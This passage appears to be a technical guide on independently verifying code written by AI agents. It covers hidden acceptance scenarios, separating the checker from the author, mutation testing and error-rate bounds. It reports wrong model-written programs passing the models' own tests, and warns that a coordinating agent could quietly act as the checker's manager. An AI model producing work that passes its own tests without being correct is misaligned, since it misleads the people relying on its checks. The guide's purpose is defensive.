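An *acceptance scenario* describes a situation and its required result in everyday language: "A customer whose goods cost exactly 50 pays nothing for delivery." The shop can write several before development starts and keep them where the agent can't read or change them. In the experiment with complete programs, nine wrong programs from the open model gpt-oss-20b passed the model's own tests, but a check that used the researchers' additional input rejected eight of them. The same comparison didn't succeed for a second open model, so eight out of nine may be an unusually good result.

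A hidden scenario can still be wrong. If the model that wrote the program also writes the scenarios, they can contain the same misreading of the requirement or test for behavior nobody asked for. Someone should be able to point to the sentence in the requirement that supports each expected result.

Hidden scenarios become less useful if the agent can keep revising its work after each failure, as the earlier results on overfitted patches suggest. The shop can use some scenarios during development and save others for the final decision. After a failure in the final set, it should explain the relevant rule to the agent and write a new scenario for the next attempt.

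### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, divides a checker's independence from the developer into three parts. The standard was written for organisations, but each part has a fairly direct equivalent for AI agents.

| Kind of independence | For organisations | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers did not develop the system. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where possible | The checker starts from the requirement, without the author's plan, code or tests, and works in a separate environment |
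| Managerial | A separate organisation decides what to check and how, and reports its findings without the developers' approval | The author can't write the checker's instructions, choose its tests or edit its report |
| Financial | The developers don't control the budget for checking | The checker has its own allowance of time and computing, and earns no reward for approving the work |

Technical independence addresses shared errors most directly. A second agent that starts from the author's summary of the task has not formed its own understanding, even if it comes from another company. Under the standard, checkers may use shared tools in some cases but should test them for errors that could hide faults. Otterson's limit on output length shows why this applies to agents too.

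A checker can easily lose its managerial independence when one agent coordinates others. If the coordinating agent's goal is to finish the program, and it also writes the checker's prompt and summarises the results, it acts as both the developer and the checker's manager. The checker's full report should go directly to a person or to the system that decides whether to release the program. The user should also control changes to the requirement, as in Habeas Codicem.

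Financial independence also matters for software agents, because they work within budgets. If the author and the checker share a budget, a long series of failed repairs can leave too little for a proper review. Reserving part of the budget for the review at the start prevents this. A company that sells both the author and the checker also has an interest of its own, because it benefits when customers feel able to delegate more.

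A checking firm with its own staff, budget and reporting lines is managerially and financially independent of the developer, but it can still share the developer's errors if both use the same model. A customer who pays for an independent review should therefore ask which models each firm used, what information the checker had before it reached a conclusion, and where the expected results came from.

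## Testing the check before relying on it

A check by an independent author can still miss faults or reject good work. To find out how often it does, someone has to run it on programs that are already known to be right or wrong. This works for any check, whoever wrote it. For a test suite, it starts with three runs:

1. **On a known-correct program.** The suite should pass. The delivery test that expects a charge of 5 for an order of 50 would fail here, because the correct program charges 0.
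2. **On the program before the change.** The suite should fail, and it should fail because of a wrong result, not a crash.
3. **On several programs that are wrong in different ways.** The suite should reject every one.

All three runs are necessary because a suite that accepts everything passes the first, and one that rejects everything passes the other two. A formal specification can be tested the same way, using examples of results it should accept and results it should reject.

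The known-correct program needs to come from a source other than the model that wrote the check, because a program from that model could contain the same misreading. It can be an existing system, an accepted solution to an earlier task, or a slow but simple version written by a person. If none exists, someone who knows the requirement can work out a few results by hand.

These runs can expose a bad suite, but they don't show how often the method that produced it goes wrong. To measure that, a team can have the same model, with the same prompt and information, write suites for earlier tasks whose outcomes the team already knows. The results give the false acceptance and false alarm rates to use in the formula for how much evidence a pass provides. If the team changes the model or the prompt, it has to measure these rates again.

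### Mutation testing, step by step

Collecting wrong programs takes work, so developers often use a tool to make them. In *mutation testing*, the tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Otherwise, the mutant survives.

The table shows six mutants of the faulty delivery program, which makes delivery free only for orders above 50. The model wrote the three tests, which expect charges of 0, 5 and 5 for orders of 80, 50 and 20.

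| Change to the program | Orders whose test fails | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Greater than" becomes "less than" | 80 and 20 | Killed |
| "Greater than" becomes "greater than or equal to" | 50 | Killed |
| The threshold 50 becomes 51 | None | Survives |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 80 | Killed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | 50 and 20 | Killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return -0` | None | Behaves identically |

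The last mutant is *equivalent* to the original, because minus zero is zero. No test can kill it, so it shouldn't count. The *mutation score* is the share of the remaining mutants that the tests kill, here four out of five, or 80%.

No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people use approximations. Charoosaei and colleagues dropped any planted fault that a model couldn't write a test for. This filter can also discard real faults that are hard to detect, which makes the remaining set easier to detect.

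The mutant with a threshold of 51 survives because no test uses an order just above 50. Adding a test that expects free delivery for an order of 51 kills it and raises the score to 100%.

### A perfect score with the fault still there

The program still overcharges every customer who spends exactly 50. The fault was there before the tool made the mutants, and the tool treats the current program as correct. The mutant that uses "greater than or equal to" is the program the shop wanted, but the suite gets credit for killing it with an incorrect test.

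Correcting that test lowers the score. If a colleague changes the expected charge for an order of 50 to 0, the test fails on the current program. Mutation testing requires tests that pass before any mutation, so the colleague has to leave this one out. The other three tests, for orders of 80, 51 and 20, can't kill the "greater than or equal to" mutant, so the score falls back to 80%.

For this reason, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen consider mutation testing inapplicable for finding faults that already exist (*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, 2026). They found it informative, however, for tests that models had written from repaired code. Across 13 model configurations, those with higher average mutation scores also tended to detect more real bugs (correlation 0.86), but the relationship was weak among suites from the same model. A mutation score may therefore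 help a team choose a model, but it is little help in choosing among that model's suites.

The results are much worse when models write both the code and the tests and the code is wrong. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* evaluated small suites drawn from a pool of generated tests, each chosen to match the mutation score of the whole pool. On average, these suites triggered 32% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. Suites chosen for line or branch coverage did about as well. The researchers kept only the hardest fault for each task, so this is close to a worst case.

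Surviving mutants are still useful because each one points to an input that the tests don't cover properly. When the "greater than or equal to" mutant survives, a developer can see that no test covers an order of exactly 50 and look up the charge in the requirement. If the developer instead asks a model to kill the mutant, the model may copy the charge from the code and write the wrong test again.

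### Which wrong programs to use

Mutants resemble slips, such as a wrong operator or constant. A check that catches hundreds of mutants may still miss a misreading of the task, so the wrong programs used to test the check should also include mistakes that somebody actually made.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* evaluates test suites using 1,840 programming-contest problems and, for each, an average of about 37 wrong programs that people had submitted. The researchers measured how many of these programs a suite rejects, and for how many problems it rejects all of them.

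When models wrote both the inputs and the expected results, the test suites often rejected fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and they rejected every wrong program on fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed these suites easily. Such suites miss more human errors than model errors, so one that catches models' mistakes can look more thorough than it is.

The researchers argue for testing checks on human errors because those errors are more varied. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a team that wants to know how often its agent's mistakes get past the check needs to test it on mistakes that agent made. Human errors are still worth adding because they can expose weaknesses in the check that the agent's past mistakes don't.

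The team should find the wrong programs by some means other than the check being tested. If the set contains only programs that the check has rejected, the measured false acceptance rate will be zero. In one comparison, researchers took model-written programs that had passed the LiveCodeBench benchmark's tests and submitted them to the LeetCode website. LeetCode rejected 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. A team relying on the benchmark's tests alone would have counted the rejected programs as correct.

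For ordinary software, good sources are:

- changes by the same agent that the team later had to repair;
- faults from the project's bug reports, with the code as it was before the repair;
- programs that a developer writes on purpose to follow each plausible misreading of the requirement.

### Why more tests stop helping

The researchers also generated random inputs by computer and took the expected results from a known correct solution. Although this made the expected results right, the detection rate levelled off well below 100% as they added tests. It was 83% with 100 tests per problem on one part of the collection.

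They explain this with the formula for the effective number of correlated checks, which never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between tests. If each test has a chance *p* of catching a fault, then even with unlimited tests

```
P(at least one test catches the fault) ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/r)
```

With *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.2, the ceiling is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Like other estimates from pairwise correlations, this figure is approximate. The levelling-off in the data is stronger evidence than the formula.

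Choosing better test inputs helped more than adding more of them. In SAGA, the researchers' method, a model studies correct and incorrect human solutions before choosing inputs. On 270 recent problems, with 50 tests each, SAGA's tests rejected 90.6% of the wrong programs, compared with 81.1% for random inputs. They rejected every wrong program on 32.6% of the problems, compared with 16.7% for random inputs.

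A good average detection rate can hide tasks on which the check is poor. The suites had a detection rate of 90.6%, and each problem had about 41 wrong programs. If every program had the same independent chance of rejection, the suites would have caught all the wrong programs on fewer than 2% of the problems. They did so on 33%, so the misses must be concentrated in certain problems.

### One agent plants faults and another writes tests

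Meta uses language models to make mutants that resemble faults it has already had. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH, which they applied to faults that could expose private data:

1. One agent reads about an earlier privacy fault and plants a similar one in another part of the code.
2. The system keeps the mutant only if it builds and passes all the existing tests.
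3. Another agent judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original.
4. A third agent writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

From 10,795 classes, the system produced 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests. The judging agent considered 4,660 of them real changes, and these led to 571 new tests. Of those tests, 277 ran no new lines of code, so a team that kept tests only if they added coverage would have thrown away almost half.

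Many of the mutants were not faults, because they behaved the same as the original code. A quarter were identical to it, and in others the agent had only added a comment saying there was a bug. The judging agent alone recognised 47% of these equivalent mutants. When the researchers first stripped the added comments and removed identical copies, the combined process recognised 96%. Engineers never had to look at equivalent mutants, because no test can distinguish one from the original.

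Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 ACH tests they reviewed (90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp). They considered only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy and accepted many others because they covered edge cases. The acceptance rates show that engineers found the tests useful, but they don't show that the expected results were right. The test-writing agent is told that the existing code is "correct", so ACH protects against future faults but can also preserve present ones.

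Becker and colleagues later adapted the idea to check proposed changes at Meta. A model reads the change, its title and its summary, then lists ways that implementing the described change could go wrong. The system plants those faults in the old code, writes tests to catch them, and runs the tests on the proposed change. For 7.9% of changes, at least one test passed on the old code and failed on the new, compared with 1.6% for ACH tests written without seeing the change. Most of the alerts that reached engineers were still false alarms.

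*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, a system in which two agents take turns. One writes tests, and the other plants faults where those tests are weak. In a trial on 200 real Java bugs using the model DeepSeek V3.2, AdverTest's tests detected 66.6% of the bugs at a cost of $0.27 per method. The best competing system detected 61.4% at $0.41.

An experiment on 50 of the bugs, with another model, suggests that much of the benefit comes from the exchange between the agents. The full system detected 54% of the bugs, compared with 26% without the exchange and 34% with feedback about coverage alone. Replacing the fault-planting agent with an ordinary mutation tool gave 46%, but that is a difference of only four bugs.

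AdverTest wrote its tests from the repaired code, so these results show how well the tests would catch the old bug if it returned, not how often the system would find a bug in code that is already wrong. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some planted faults were on lines that existed only because of the repair, which gave the test writer a hint it would not normally have.

Planting faults with a language model costs more than using a mutation tool, but *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) argues for comparing the cost per useful, verified fault. A mutation tool generates faults almost for free, but people can then spend a long time reviewing ones that don't matter. The model did better when it could see the existing tests, because it could aim at what they missed.

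### How many faults are enough

Suppose a check rejects all 30 wrong programs in a set. Its false acceptance rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *f*, the chance of no misses among *n* independent faults is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

```
upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

| Faults tested, with no misses | Upper limit on the false acceptance rate |
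|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A check that catches all 30 faults in a test could still have a false acceptance rate as high as about 10%. If it misses one of the 30, the upper limit is 14.9%. The same calculation works for false alarms if the check is tested on correct programs instead of wrong ones.

In the earlier example, where 70% of programs are correct and 95% of those pass, an upper limit of 9.5% on the check's miss rate is just enough to be 95% sure that an accepted program is correct. Being 99% sure would require the check to catch more than 130 faults without missing any.

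The rule holds only if the faults are independent and representative. If 30 programs contain ten mistakes in three versions each, they are closer to ten faults than to 30, and the limit is about 26%. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs can share a mistake even when they fail on different tests. Three hundred mutants of a single function don't justify the 1% in the last row, because they aren't a sample of the mistakes the agent makes.

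A wrong program also stops being a fair test of the check once someone has used it to improve the check. If a developer adds a test because a wrong program passed the suite, the suite will reject that program from then on, but this isn't evidence that it will reject other wrong programs.

### A worked acceptance decision

Suppose the shop asks an agent to correct the free-delivery threshold and handle vouchers. The owner has settled the earlier ambiguity by deciding that the threshold applies to the total *after* the voucher. Before the agent starts, the team agrees on what to check and what would stop the change.

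| Item | Who supplies it | What the team measures | What blocks the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement, with examples | The shop's owner | Whether every example has a definite charge | An example the owner hasn't settled |
| Acceptance tests | A second agent that sees only the requirement | Whether the requirement supports each expected charge | An expected charge with no support |
| Known-correct program | A developer | Tests that fail on it | Any failure the developer hasn't resolved |
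| Program before the change | The project's history | The result of the test for an order of 50 | A pass, or a failure caused by a crash |
| Known-wrong programs | The developer | Programs that pass all the tests | Any program that passes |
| Results on earlier tasks | The team's records | False acceptance and false alarm rates | Less than a 95% chance that an accepted change is correct |
| The change itself | The first agent, which can't see or edit the tests | Test results on a clean copy | Any failure |

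The owner chose 95% because the shop can easily refund a wrong delivery charge. For code that takes payments, the owner might ask for 99%.

The second agent writes four tests. Delivery should be free for orders of 80 and 50, and should cost 5 for an order of 49.99 and for an order of 55 with a voucher for 10. The developer finds support for each charge in the requirement, and all four tests pass on the known-correct program.

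The old program fails the test for an order of 50 because it charges 5, which is the right reason. It also fails the voucher test, but only because it doesn't accept vouchers and crashes. That failure doesn't show that the test would catch a mishandled voucher, so the developer has to use the known-wrong programs to check that.

| Known-wrong program | Test that rejects it |
|---|---|
| Free delivery only above 50 | Order of 50 |
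| Uses the total before the voucher | Order of 55 with a voucher for 10 |
| Rounds the total to a whole number first | Order of 49.99 |
| Never gives free delivery with a voucher | None |

The last wrong program passes the tests, which blocks the change. The developer adds a test for an order of 60 with a voucher for 10, confirms with the owner that delivery should be free, and repeats all the runs. This time the tests reject all four wrong programs.

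The team can't estimate a false acceptance rate from four hand-picked programs, so it uses its records of earlier tasks. In those tasks, test suites that the same model wrote in the same way rejected all 30 wrong changes, each from a different task, and 2 of 40 correct ones. About 70% of the agent's changes were correct before checking. If the false acceptance rate is at its upper limit of 9.5% and the false alarm rate is the measured 5%, an accepted change has about a 96% chance of being correct. If the false alarm rate were 15%, about the highest rate consistent with these records, the chance would still be above 95%.

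If the suites had missed one of the 30 wrong changes, the figure would have been 93.7%, and the team would have blocked the change. For a function this short, the easiest next step would then be for the developer to read the code against the requirement rather than collect more faults.

The agent's change passes all five tests on a clean copy. The developer also runs a mutation tool on it and finds no surviving mutants that behave differently, so the team accepts the change. If a customer later reports a wrong charge, the team adds the faulty version to its records as a miss. One miss in 31 would put the next change below the owner's limit.
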